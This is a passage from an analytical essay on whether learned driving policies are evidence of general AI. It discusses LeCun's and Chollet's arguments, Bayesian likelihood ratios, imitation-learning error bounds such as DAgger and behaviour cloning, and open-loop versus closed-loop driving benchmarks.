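LeCun does not count driverless taxis as evidence against premise 2. According to a transcript of his June 2026 talk at ETH Zurich, he called them very heavily engineered, with extra sensors and other aids. He also said at Columbia University that existing autonomous vehicles "cheat", as reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

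The usual reply is that the teenager had already learned a lot before starting to drive. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the 17-year-old to a network that has had nearly two decades of general training and then gets a short, specialised course in driving. A video game experiment supports the idea that earlier learning helps people a lot with a new task. MIT Technology Review (2018) describes how a team led by Rachit Dubey altered the game's pictures so that players could no longer use what they knew about the world. When the team disguised the meaning of familiar things, such as fire, people took longer to finish. When it hid which parts of the picture were objects, many refused to play until the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. A learning algorithm usually learned the altered versions as fast as the original, because it had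 never relied on such knowledge.

LeCun agrees with the facts in this reply. His own explanation in 2022 was that people pick up an enormous amount of background knowledge by watching the world. For example, a teenager who has never driven on snow knows that it is slippery. But pointing out that teenagers have this knowledge doesn't answer his question, which is why machines don't acquire it and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

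The reply does shrink the gap. By LeCun's own estimate, a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, which at the same rate makes 64,000 hours by the age of 16. One million hours of recorded driving is 50,000 times as much as 20 hours of practice, but only about 16 times as much as the teenager's whole waking life. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also counts the 16 years, but still finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. By the 64,000-hour count, that would mean at least 64 million hours of driving. If Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day is right, Tesla's cars produce that much in about two weeks. But Tesla trains on selected samples, so the size of the gap depends on whether one counts the data that companies collect or the data their networks use.

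The hours also differ in kind, since almost none of the teenager's 64,000 hours involved controlling a car, while all of the fleet's did. The teenager's example shows that general experience transfers very well to driving. The forward argument requires transfer from driving to everything else, and the example is no evidence for that.

Kendall's company has the best counter-evidence about learning speed. When its system moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance, and he says each later market took far less. That is much closer to 20 hours than to millions. But the network could already drive, so the fairer comparison is with a licensed British driver adjusting to American roads, which takes an afternoon or so.

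LeCun conceded in a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that it was "entirely possible" that Level 5 cars would come without common sense, though engineers would have to map the whole world, write special rules for odd situations and collect enough data on strange events. At ETH Zurich he went further and said that with enough resources people could probably build a machine for any single task, including self-driving.

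If LeCun is right, Level 5 can be reached either through general understanding or through an immense amount of work on driving alone. We could then infer little about general ability from a Level 5 car, because it could have come by either route. We can infer more from its absence, which suggests that nobody has finished either one. LeCun can therefore consistently cite today's lack of Level 5 cars as evidence against general ability without counting their eventual arrival as evidence for it. But he can't treat that lack as strong evidence, because cost and liability could also explain it.

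### Skill and the ability to handle the unforeseen

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, supplied the vocabulary that this dispute needs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill, which is how well a system does a given task, from generalization, which is how well it handles situations unlike those it has met before. He then grades generalization:

- Local generalization is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, given plenty of examples to learn from. A classifier that has seen thousands of cats and dogs and sorts new photographs of them has it.
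- Broad generalization is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks and settings without more human help, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a Level 5 car and a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. Chollet counted humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as the only example.

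On these definitions, even a Level 5 car would not fully support the argument from driving to general ability. Chollet describes broad generalization as human-level ability in a *single* wide domain, and he lists driving and household work as separate domains. A car that could handle anything on the road would show that a machine can be flexible, but not that the same machine could be flexible at household work.

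A system can also perform well without generalizing broadly, because developers can raise its skill by building in their own knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more data. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right action, and in each new situation takes the action stored with the most similar one. Its ability to generalize is tiny and never grows, but with enough closely spaced examples it would play any video game well. Kendall made much the same concession when he said that a system with unlimited training data would be little more than a lookup table.

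This is the main trouble with premise 3 of the forward argument, that a machine which performs a task well has the abilities the task requires. People make that inference about each other, usually correctly, because someone who plays excellent chess must have learned it with the same general mind they use for everything else. But Deep Blue played excellent chess by searching through moves, and as Chollet observes, neither the program nor what its makers learned carried over to much besides similar board games. Musk says that driving requires real-world AI, but he may be describing what it requires of people.

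In 2019 people already disagreed about whether a system could learn to drive just by training on enough data. Chollet thought this impractical for Level 5, and cited a result in which 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by plain imitation. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that data from Tesla's half a million cars "should be enough to cover every possible case". Chollet replied, in effect, that there are too many rare situations for any realistic amount of data to cover.

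Zaremba's optimism about Tesla weakens the argument from driving to general ability. If the cars succeed because their data cover every case, they succeed in the way the lookup program does, and their success would be almost no evidence about a machine in a kitchen for which nobody has such data. Chollet's pessimism strengthens the argument. If no amount of data can cover the road, a car that can drive anywhere must be handling situations it has no examples of, which is the ability the argument needs. Kendall shares this view of the road, saying that a car meets something new on every drive and that no company will ever have seen it all in training. Of the two businessmen, he has the better argument for generality, because it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet.

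Chollet also points out that a situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who have prepared the system for it. This matters for driving because Wayve, like other companies, looks for the scenarios its system handles badly and concentrates training on them. The practice is sensible and makes the cars safer, but it also means that some of their apparent flexibility comes from engineers who noticed a problem and fixed it. A fair test of the system alone would use situations that neither it nor its developers had seen.

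### How much good driving should change one's mind

All these objections are about how surprising good driving would be if general physical ability were still a long way off. Probability theory has a way to express that. Let $H$ be the claim that general ability is near, and define "near" as within five years, a machine that can do most unfamiliar household and workplace jobs after about as much teaching as a person needs. Let $E$ be the observation that learned policies drive well in city traffic with a human supervising. Then

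$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the good driving if general ability is near divided by its probability if general ability is not near. When the two probabilities are about equal, the driving should hardly change anybody's mind, however impressive it is.

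Suppose someone starts out giving $H$ a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four, and thinks that if general ability were near, good supervised driving would be 90% likely. These numbers, like the others below, are invented to show how the reasoning works. The result depends almost entirely on the remaining quantity:

| Chance of good supervised driving even if general ability is not near | Likelihood ratio | Probability that general ability is near, up from 20% |
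|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

Someone who accepts Musk's premise that machines cannot drive well without much of general ability, and applies it to supervised cars, belongs in the first row. Chollet's and LeCun's arguments push toward the last row, as does history. Brooks recalls the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announcing in 1987 that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich, and Carnegie Mellon's car steered itself across most of the United States in 1995. General physical ability was not near in either year. City streets are much harder than motorways, so these precedents don't settle the question, but they make 10% look far too low. The figure also looks too low because a supervising driver lets a system look good while it still fails in rare cases. Christiano says he learned from his lost bets that the gap between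 "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from outside.

The absence of Level 5 cars is evidence against general ability being near. Suppose that, given good supervised driving, the chance that Level 5 would still be missing today is 70% if general ability is near and 95% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.74, which lowers the probability in the middle row from 27% to 22% and nearly cancels the evidence from supervised driving. If cost, liability and the difficulty of proving safety would probably have kept Level 5 cars off the road anyway, the 70% should be more like 90%, and the probability falls only to 26%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on why Level 5 has been delayed.

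Better evidence would be a result that driving-specific skill could not easily produce. Wayve's quick adaptation to new countries comes closer to this. If that result were 50% likely with general ability near and 20% likely otherwise, it would raise a starting probability of 20% that general ability is near to about 38%. The 20% likelihood may be too low, though, since a network could learn American road signs quickly and still be unable to load a dishwasher. A larger shift would come if a driving network learned a household job much faster than an otherwise identical network that had never driven, because skill confined to roads would not help it learn the job.

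## Theory: what imitating a driver can and cannot guarantee

How much good driving reveals about general ability depends on how far a machine can get by copying alone. Learning theorists have studied this question since at least 2010, mostly by calculating how much worse than the expert an imitator can perform.

### How small copying errors grow

Suppose a policy copies human steering almost perfectly in the middle of the lane, then once steers slightly too far left. The next camera image shows the road from a little left of centre. Careful drivers are seldom there, so the network was trained on fewer examples of that view, and its next action is likely to be a little worse. The car moves further left, where examples are scarcer still. As Pomerleau found with his van, competent driving provides few examples of how to return to the centre.

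Let $e$ be the chance, per step, that the policy picks an action the expert would not have picked, averaged over the states the expert visited. (A state is the car's position and speed together with everything around it.) Over a drive of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one wrong action is at most $Te$. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the car somewhere no expert has been, and every later action is bad as well, which costs up to $T$ bad steps. Multiplying the two gives the classic bound:

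$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive in which each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University proved this result in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out to solve the problem it describes in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

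A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second has $T = 6{,}000$ steps. If $e$ is 0.00001, or one wrong action in about 2.8 hours of driving, the bound allows an average of 360 bad steps per drive, or 36 seconds of bad driving. About 94% of drives would contain no wrong action, and in the worst case the other 6% would be bad from start to finish.

An example by Matti Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, shows that the worst case is more than a loose estimate. In it, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. When the learner works from its own output, one mistake corrupts what follows. With the same $e$ and $T$, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 173 mistakes. For larger values of $e$, the bound becomes useless. If $e$ were one in a thousand, it would allow 36,000 bad steps in a drive of 6,000.

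Small errors usually do less harm in a real car than this, because a few centimetres of drift doesn't put the car in completely unfamiliar conditions. But the bound uses no information about lanes or cars, so it doesn't reflect that.

### Letting the expert label the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
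2. That policy drives, with the expert optionally taking some of the decisions, and the system records every state the car gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new examples join all the old ones, and training produces a new policy from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times, and the developers keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

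The training data now include the off-centre views that the learner's own mistakes produce, each with the expert's correction. For a policy whose error rate is $e$ in the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe$$

The new quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so it is smaller when errors are easier to recover from. In the ten-minute drive, $Te$ is 0.06. If an expert could always recover within two seconds, or 20 steps, $u$ would be 20 and the bound would be 1.2 bad steps, compared with 360 for plain imitation.

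Some of that improvement comes from using the same $e$ in both formulas. Plain imitation needs a low error rate only in states the expert visited, while DAgger needs one across the wider range of states the learner gets into, which is harder to achieve. The guarantee is also weakest for the most serious errors, because no expert can undo a collision. For an error that leads straight to one, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 360.

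Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which a linear controller steered a kart along a track floating in space. The kart kept falling off under plain imitation, and more laps from the expert didn't help because they were much alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get unstuck.

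Using DAgger on a public road would mean letting a half-trained policy drive badly so that someone could label the states it reached with the correct actions. The shifted camera images that Pomerleau and the NVIDIA team used give part of the benefit without the danger. A supervised fleet is another substitute, because a driver who takes over supplies an expert action in a state that the policy reached by itself. These takeovers cover only the mistakes that drivers notice, and only from the moment they act.

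### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that whether plain imitation is fundamentally worse than learning with an expert on call depends on how one trains. For years the natural conclusion had been that it is worse. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave the expert's action, so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one.

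Their proof rests on a simple observation about whole drives. Start the expert and the policy from the same place. Until the first time they disagree, they are in exactly the same states. The chance that they disagree at least once is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, and recordings of the expert are enough to control it. With $n$ recorded drives, the policy's shortfall is at most

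$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total score for a drive, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the drive does not appear. If the score builds up step by step, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with DAgger when errors are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method can improve on this in general, even if it can question the expert.

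The result holds under three conditions. The same network must make the decisions at every step, which is true of driving policies. The expert must always do the same thing in the same state. The expert's behaviour must be among the policies that training can choose from.

Human drivers meet neither of the last two conditions. Behind a double-parked van, some wait and others pass. When the expert varies like this, the shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of drives, and the number needed can again grow with $T^2$. Drivers also turn their heads, hear sirens and remember a road from last week, so a network fed by cameras may be unable to match them however long it trains. If the best available policy errs at some rate, the length of the drive can multiply that error, unless the mismatch is small in a much stricter sense. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking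 robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator do worse, but the expert and learner were neural networks with the same design.

The formula also gives weak guarantees for large networks. A network with a million adjustable numbers of eight bits each can take $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and the natural logarithm of that is about 5.5 million. The bound would need more than 44 million recorded drives to guarantee anything, which is about 840 years of driving at ten minutes per drive. Networks used on the road are much bigger than this example. Large networks learn from far less data than the bound requires, for reasons the theorem does not capture.

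*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when an expert's demonstrations are noisy, any method that learns only from recordings can need data that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The main factor in its upper bound is $1/(1-\eta)^{T+2}$, where $\eta$ is the noise level and $T$ is the number of steps. For 6,000 steps, this factor is about 400 if $\eta$ is 0.001 and about $10^{26}$ if $\eta$ is 0.01.

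A neighbouring field has a better result for the case where no available policy matches the expert. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) is about models that generate a sequence one item at a time, as language models do. It gives an efficient algorithm that cuts the worst-case multiplication of error from $T$ to $\sqrt{T}$ (from 6,000 to about 77 for 6,000 steps), and proves that no efficient algorithm of the same type can do better in general. Nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to steering a car.

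The value of having an expert on call also depends on how one measures the expert's labeling. Foster and colleagues count whole drives, whereas *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each state an expert labels and proves that, by this measure, a version of DAgger beats plain imitation when errors are easy to recover from. Counting states suits driving fairly well, since an expert's time is expensive and most of a drive is uneventful.

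### Why steering is harder to copy than moves in a game

All of these bounds depend on whether the learner chooses the same action as the expert. That makes sense for chess moves or the buttons of a game controller, but steering is continuous, so a policy that is a thousandth of a degree off has, strictly, chosen a different action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to an expert's continuous actions and still never match them exactly. If every mismatch counts as an error, $e$ is 1 and the classic bound guarantees nothing.

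Theorists therefore measure how far apart the actions are and ask how the distance grows. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) splits the answer into the copying error along the expert's route and an amplification factor that depends on the physical system:

$$\frac{L_a}{\beta}\left(\exp(\beta t) - 1\right)$$

Here $L_a$ reflects how strongly actions move the system, and $\beta$ is the rate at which small deviations grow. With $L_a = 1$, the factor after ten seconds is about 295 if $\beta$ is 0.5 per second and about 10.5 if $\beta$ is 0.01 per second. For small $\beta$, the growth is roughly proportional to time.

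Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation need not be safe even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. They considered imitators that are smooth, have no memory and add the same randomness, if any, in every state. For some stable systems with a smooth, predictable expert, every such imitator makes errors that grow with the number of steps $T$ at least as fast as $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. At that rate, a one-centimetre error becomes 1.3 metres in a hundred steps.

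A simplified version of their construction shows why. Let $x$ be the distance from the expert's route and $u$ the correction, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u_t$$

The sign is fixed but unknown. In one world, an uncorrected error stays on the same side of the route as it grows, and in the other it swings from side to side as it grows. The expert never leaves the route, so the recordings look identical in both worlds. Near the route, a smooth policy without memory behaves like $u = kx$ for some fixed $k$. Choosing $k = -1.05$ removes the error completely in the first world but multiplies it by 2.1 at every step in the second. The best compromise is $k = 0$, which still multiplies the error by 1.05 at every step in both. A policy with memory could work out the sign from how the error moved. In the full two-dimensional version, doing nothing would have been stable, and the error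 grows because the policy copies the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this version, random control inputs did better over time than every trained policy.

Researchers have proved that if a system is unstable without control, errors can double at every step for any method that learns only from recordings, whatever kind of policy it produces. But they also proved that plain imitation avoids this compounding when the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the ideal route.

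A car falls between these cases. A heading error of one degree does not fade by itself, but it does not grow rapidly either. At 50 km/h it moves the car sideways by about 24 centimetres every second until it is corrected. Many driving policies also output a path for a conventional controller to follow. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that such a controller stabilises the system the policy is learning to command. According to *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026), how firmly the controller is tuned also affects how errors grow. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, still measured drift in simulation with a controller of this kind.

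Zhang and colleagues also proved that two common practices in robotics prevent errors from growing exponentially, without repeatedly consulting the expert. If the system is stable, the policy can predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before using new sensor readings, which is called action chunking. If the system is unstable, developers can add small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries.

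Chunking seems to help because the policy acts on older observations, from before errors had built up. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) proved that a policy which takes one action at a time from an older observation has the same worst-case bound as chunking. Over 100 steps, with ten actions per chunk or a ten-step delay, the worst-case error growth falls from $2^{100}$ to $11^{10}$, about 26 billion. They add that the growth is only quadratic when the policy commands positions directly. Acting on old observations can add risk in traffic, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, and a pedestrian can step out in that time.

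Another approach is to divide the actions into bins, as Pomerleau did by giving ALVINN a fixed list of steering directions. A policy can then match the expert's bin exactly, but the rounding error remains no matter how much data developers collect. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that this error grows only polynomially if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a particular statistical sense.

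Because of these remedies, a car that drives for hours without drifting off the road is weaker evidence of general perception and control. Well-spread recordings, a good path-following controller and a large stock of driver corrections can all keep errors from compounding, and none requires any ability that would be useful away from roads.

### Situations missing from the recordings

The error rate $e$ is an average, so common situations dominate it. In the simulator data that Kieto used, nearly 90% of the examples showed straight driving, even though the recording procedure deliberately balanced the manoeuvres. The network's error on right turns stayed about twice as high as on straight roads. Rare situations affect the average even less. Always failing in a situation that takes up one step in a million would add only 0.000001 to $e$, a tenth of the value in the ten-minute example.

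The chance of meeting something entirely new is harder to pin down, since nobody can count what has never happened. But there is a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort $n$ observations into kinds and let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Then

$$P(\text{next observation is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can remove each observation in turn and check whether any of the others is of the same kind. There will be no match only if its kind appeared once, which is true of $N_1$ of the $n$ observations.

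In the earlier example, a car meets each of ten thousand kinds of odd situation once in a million miles on average. After a million miles of recording, about 3,680 kinds will have appeared exactly once. If each mile counts as one observation, the estimate is 0.00368 new kinds per mile, or one every 272 miles.

More data soon solves the problem in that example because all its kinds are equally rare. In real driving, some kinds are probably rarer than others. The example could also include 100,000 kinds that each occur once in ten million miles, and a million kinds that each occur once in a hundred million miles.

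| Miles recorded | Average distance to the next new kind, with 10,000 equally rare kinds | The same, with the two rarer groups added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 272 miles | 44 miles |
| 10 million | 2.2 million miles | 79 miles |
| 100 million | practically never | 272 miles |

At first, ten times as much recording less than doubles the distance in the last column. The numbers are invented, but a developer can tell which column a fleet resembles by checking how quickly $N_1/n$ falls as recordings accumulate.

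The estimate depends on what we count as a kind of situation, and finer distinctions produce more novelty. It also assumes that the future resembles the past, so a count made in Phoenix does not apply to Oslo in January. Most importantly, it measures how often a driver meets new kinds of situations, not how often the driver fails in them. Human drivers meet new situations throughout their lives and handle nearly all of them. The rate of failures caused by novelty is the rate of novelty multiplied by the chance of failing in a new situation. By broad generalization, Chollet means that this chance is low.

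Henry Liu and Shuo Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that rarity also severely hampers learning. Dangerous events are so uncommon that almost all the data carry no information about them. Suppose training adjusts a network on batches of 1,000 clips, and a dangerous event appears in one clip in a million. Then, on average, 999 batches out of 1,000 contain no example, and the remaining one contains a single dangerous clip among 999 ordinary ones. The problem gets worse as a system improves, because its remaining failures are rarer.

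Developers respond by focusing training on the situations their systems handle badly, as Wayve does, or by simulating dangerous scenes. Both methods work for kinds of danger that someone has recorded or imagined, but neither finds new ones.

### The 2016 case against end-to-end training

In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argued against end-to-end training on the grounds that rare events take many examples to learn. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* compares it with building a system from separately trained, meaningful parts. For tasks that demand extremely high accuracy, such as driving, the paper describes cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples.

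A toy calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a danger exists only when a van door is open, a person is hidden behind it and a cyclist is approaching. Suppose also that each of these occurs independently in one scene in a thousand. In 100,000 scenes, a separate detector for each condition would have about 100 examples to learn from. A network that had to learn the right response from the full combination would need about 100 billion scenes to get 100 examples. Each additional condition of the same rarity would multiply that number by a thousand, while the separate detectors would still need only 100,000 scenes.

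The calculation assumes that the network cannot learn the three things separately from ordinary driving and then combine them. If it can, most of the gap disappears. The 2016 result shows only that the gap exists in some cases, and experiments would have to show whether city driving is one of them. The comparison also leaves out the detail that a modular system loses when one part passes its output to the next, which more examples cannot recover.

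Later practice has weakened the argument without refuting it. Tesla's end-to-end network handles ordinary city streets under supervision, and Tesla's fleet is large enough to meet some very large sample requirements. But many end-to-end designs also train on side tasks, which provide some of the component labels that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wanted. Their claim was also about extreme accuracy, which supervised driving does not test because the driver catches the car's rare failures.

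### What the theorems leave open

Most of these results describe the worst case. The lower bounds rely on systems designed to be difficult, and Foster and colleagues call some of their own examples "somewhat contrived". A policy can do far better than its bound, so neither $T^2e$ nor $1.05^T$ predicts how a particular car will drive. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case even when the learner can question the expert, but this applies to tabular problems, in which the learner infers nothing about one state from another. Neural networks are useful because they do make such inferences, and the theorems offer little guidance on how well they do so on a street.

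The bounds also compare the policy only with the expert it copied, on the task the expert was performing. Ross and colleagues' results hold for any way of scoring a drive that keeps each step's cost between 0 and 1, but the states must still be those of driving, and the expert must still be a driver. A policy may have a tiny $e$ on the road, but its $e$ in a kitchen is undefined until someone records what an expert does there. The mathematics neither rules out that a driving network would learn kitchen work quickly nor gives a reason to expect it.

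## Experiments: how imitation-trained policies drive when they control the car

The theorems limit how badly an imitation-trained policy can drive, but finding out how well a particular policy drives requires a test. Researchers use two kinds. An open-loop test gives the policy recorded scenes and compares its proposed actions with what the human driver did. The policy's actions don't change the recording, so if it steers too close to the double-parked van, the next image still shows the view from where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and the next image shows the view from wherever its last action took the car.

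Open-loop tests are repeatable and need few resources, and researchers relied on them for years. Closed-loop tests need either a real road or a simulator that can render views nobody recorded.

### Good open-loop scores without a camera

For end-to-end networks, the usual open-loop test was nuScenes, 5.5 hours of recordings from Boston and Singapore. A network had to predict the car's positions over the next few seconds, and researchers measured how many metres each prediction was from where the car actually went. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues showed that a small network could do well on this test without any images. Their network, AD-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and recent path, plus a route command such as "turn left". In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues matched the best systems with a simple network that knew only the car's own speed and acceleration, as Wang,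 Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*

A car going straight at 50 km/h usually travels about 14 metres in the next second, and a network can learn to predict that without camera images. Because most driving in nuScenes is this simple, a low error did not show that a network had used its cameras, let alone understood the scene.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the same measure predicts closed-loop driving, using seven networks with published results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the open-source simulator CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route a car completes by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. UniAD, a widely cited network, had the smallest open-loop error of the seven (0.73 metres) but the second-lowest driving score (37.7). Hydra-NeXt had the highest score, 65.9, with a larger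 error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the more accurate network always drove better. With only seven networks, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found more agreement between open-loop and closed-loop tests on harder scenes. They filmed traffic for 100 hours from poles at 15 Beijing intersections, rebuilt 800 scenes in CARLA and trained the networks on 400 of them. In the open-loop test, AD-MLP's predictions were off by 8.36 metres on average, compared with 0.89 to 1.08 metres for three camera-based networks. When the networks controlled the car, AD-MLP drove 1% of its test scenes successfully and the camera-based networks drove 30% to 47%. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests still have some value when the scenes are complex enough.

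AD-MLP's failure is weak evidence that hard scenes expose networks that cannot see, because the network probably failed to learn from its 400 clips. Its average error just one second ahead was 4.98 metres. Predicting that the car would keep its present speed and direction would be only 4 metres off if the driver braked about as hard as a dry road allows, and much closer in ordinary driving. The two tests still ranked the three camera-based networks differently. VAD had the smallest error and succeeded in 35% of scenes, while UniAD had the largest error and succeeded in 47%.

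Newer open-loop tests do better because they score the simulated outcome of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. In NAVSIM, the policy makes one four-second plan, which the software simulates among recorded traffic and scores for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. For eight networks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress component alone and only 0.45 for the collision component, partly because all eight networks had nearly perfect collision scores.

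One exception is SafeDrive, a network especially good at avoiding collisions, which came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, two planners earned almost equal closed-loop scores, one by driving more aggressively and the other by committing fewer offences. Open-loop replay could not show that trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

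### What goes wrong when the policy drives

Plain imitation can produce a capable driving policy on an empty road. In Kieto's simulator study, about seven minutes of manual driving produced a policy that could follow the road in one CARLA town, though it crashed in roughly one run in ten. Kieto then collected 3.3 hours of driving from CARLA's built-in autopilot on two maps. A program listed the possible turns from every starting point and kept a recording only if the autopilot had made a turn still needed for the dataset. The policy trained on these recordings drove for hours without a collision, including on routes absent from its training data. It also drove in a town that was not in its training data and steered back onto the road after large deviations.

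The policy makes 72,000 decisions in an hour of this driving. The classic $T^2e$ bound guarantees less than one bad step in that hour only if the error rate is below one in five billion. The policy's error rate was surely far higher, so its errors did not compound as they would in the worst case.

The experiment is less informative about coverage. Kieto increased the variety of the recordings, the amount of data and the expert's consistency at the same time, and judged the closed-loop runs by watching them rather than by logging failures. The simulator also helped the policy by supplying points along the centre of the lane ahead, computed from an exact map and the car's exact position, so a car that had drifted off the road still received directions back. The roads had no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the autopilot that served as expert ignored traffic lights.

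Camera-based networks do much worse in traffic on streets rebuilt from real recordings, and Lin and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. Observation mismatch means the policy's own actions lead to views missing from its training data. Objective mismatch means training rewarded resemblance to the human driver, while the car's task is to finish the route safely. The team rebuilt nuScenes scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured blobs that a computer can redraw from any nearby viewpoint. Three networks predicted about as accurately from the redrawn images as from the real ones, so poor image quality was not the problem. Once UniAD controlled the car, however, its error grew quickly with time.

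Their remedy has a part for each cause. They let the trained network drive in simulation while randomly distorting its plans, and recorded what happened. From these records they trained an adapter, which shifts the network's plan toward the alternatives that worked best. They also trained a value model, which estimates how well a plan will turn out, judged by route, lane position, collisions and speed. In 70 scenes from a city that was not in the new data, the two together raised UniAD's driving score from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100.

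The value model without the adapter also reached 60.9. Two networks that imitated the simulated drives, without a value model, scored only about 35, below the best unmodified network (41.9). On ordinary scenes, then, judging plans by their consequences mattered more than seeing a wider range of views. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the value model had also learned from the new views. But in ten scenes with deliberately aggressive vehicles, the adapter raised route completion by about 20%.

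#### openpilot in a simulated city

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran the same kind of test on openpilot, comma.ai's open-source Level 2 system, which people use on real roads. They tested it on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that redraws real scenes as the car moves through them. A policy scored zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres from its route. Otherwise, it scored up to 1 according to its progress.

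openpilot averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 scenes. In 132 of those it left the road or the route, and in 38 it hit something in front. This is not a fair verdict on openpilot as a product, since it is built to keep its lane and follow the car ahead, and leaves turning at intersections to the driver. It does show how much of city driving the driver had been doing.

The team then added a route input to the model and retrained 5% of its parameters, leaving the image-processing part unchanged. They first trained on recordings of human driving, including views from displaced positions like the ones Pomerleau made for ALVINN, which raised the score to 0.766. They then ran five rounds of DAgger, in which the policy drove in simulation and a program with access to the map supplied a path back to the lane from most of the places where the car had ended up. This raised the score to 0.907 and cut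 the number of zeros to about 35. The whole process took about 36 hours of computing on one graphics card.

Imitating human recordings produced most of the improvement, but further imitation didn't help. When the team also trained the policy to copy the human's path in the simulated scenes, its score fell by 0.071. Longer training on human recordings gave the best open-loop accuracy in its group, but also the largest increase in scenes where the car was at fault for a collision or for leaving the road. Gao and colleagues explain that when the car is somewhere the human never was, the recording comes from a different position at a different moment in the traffic.

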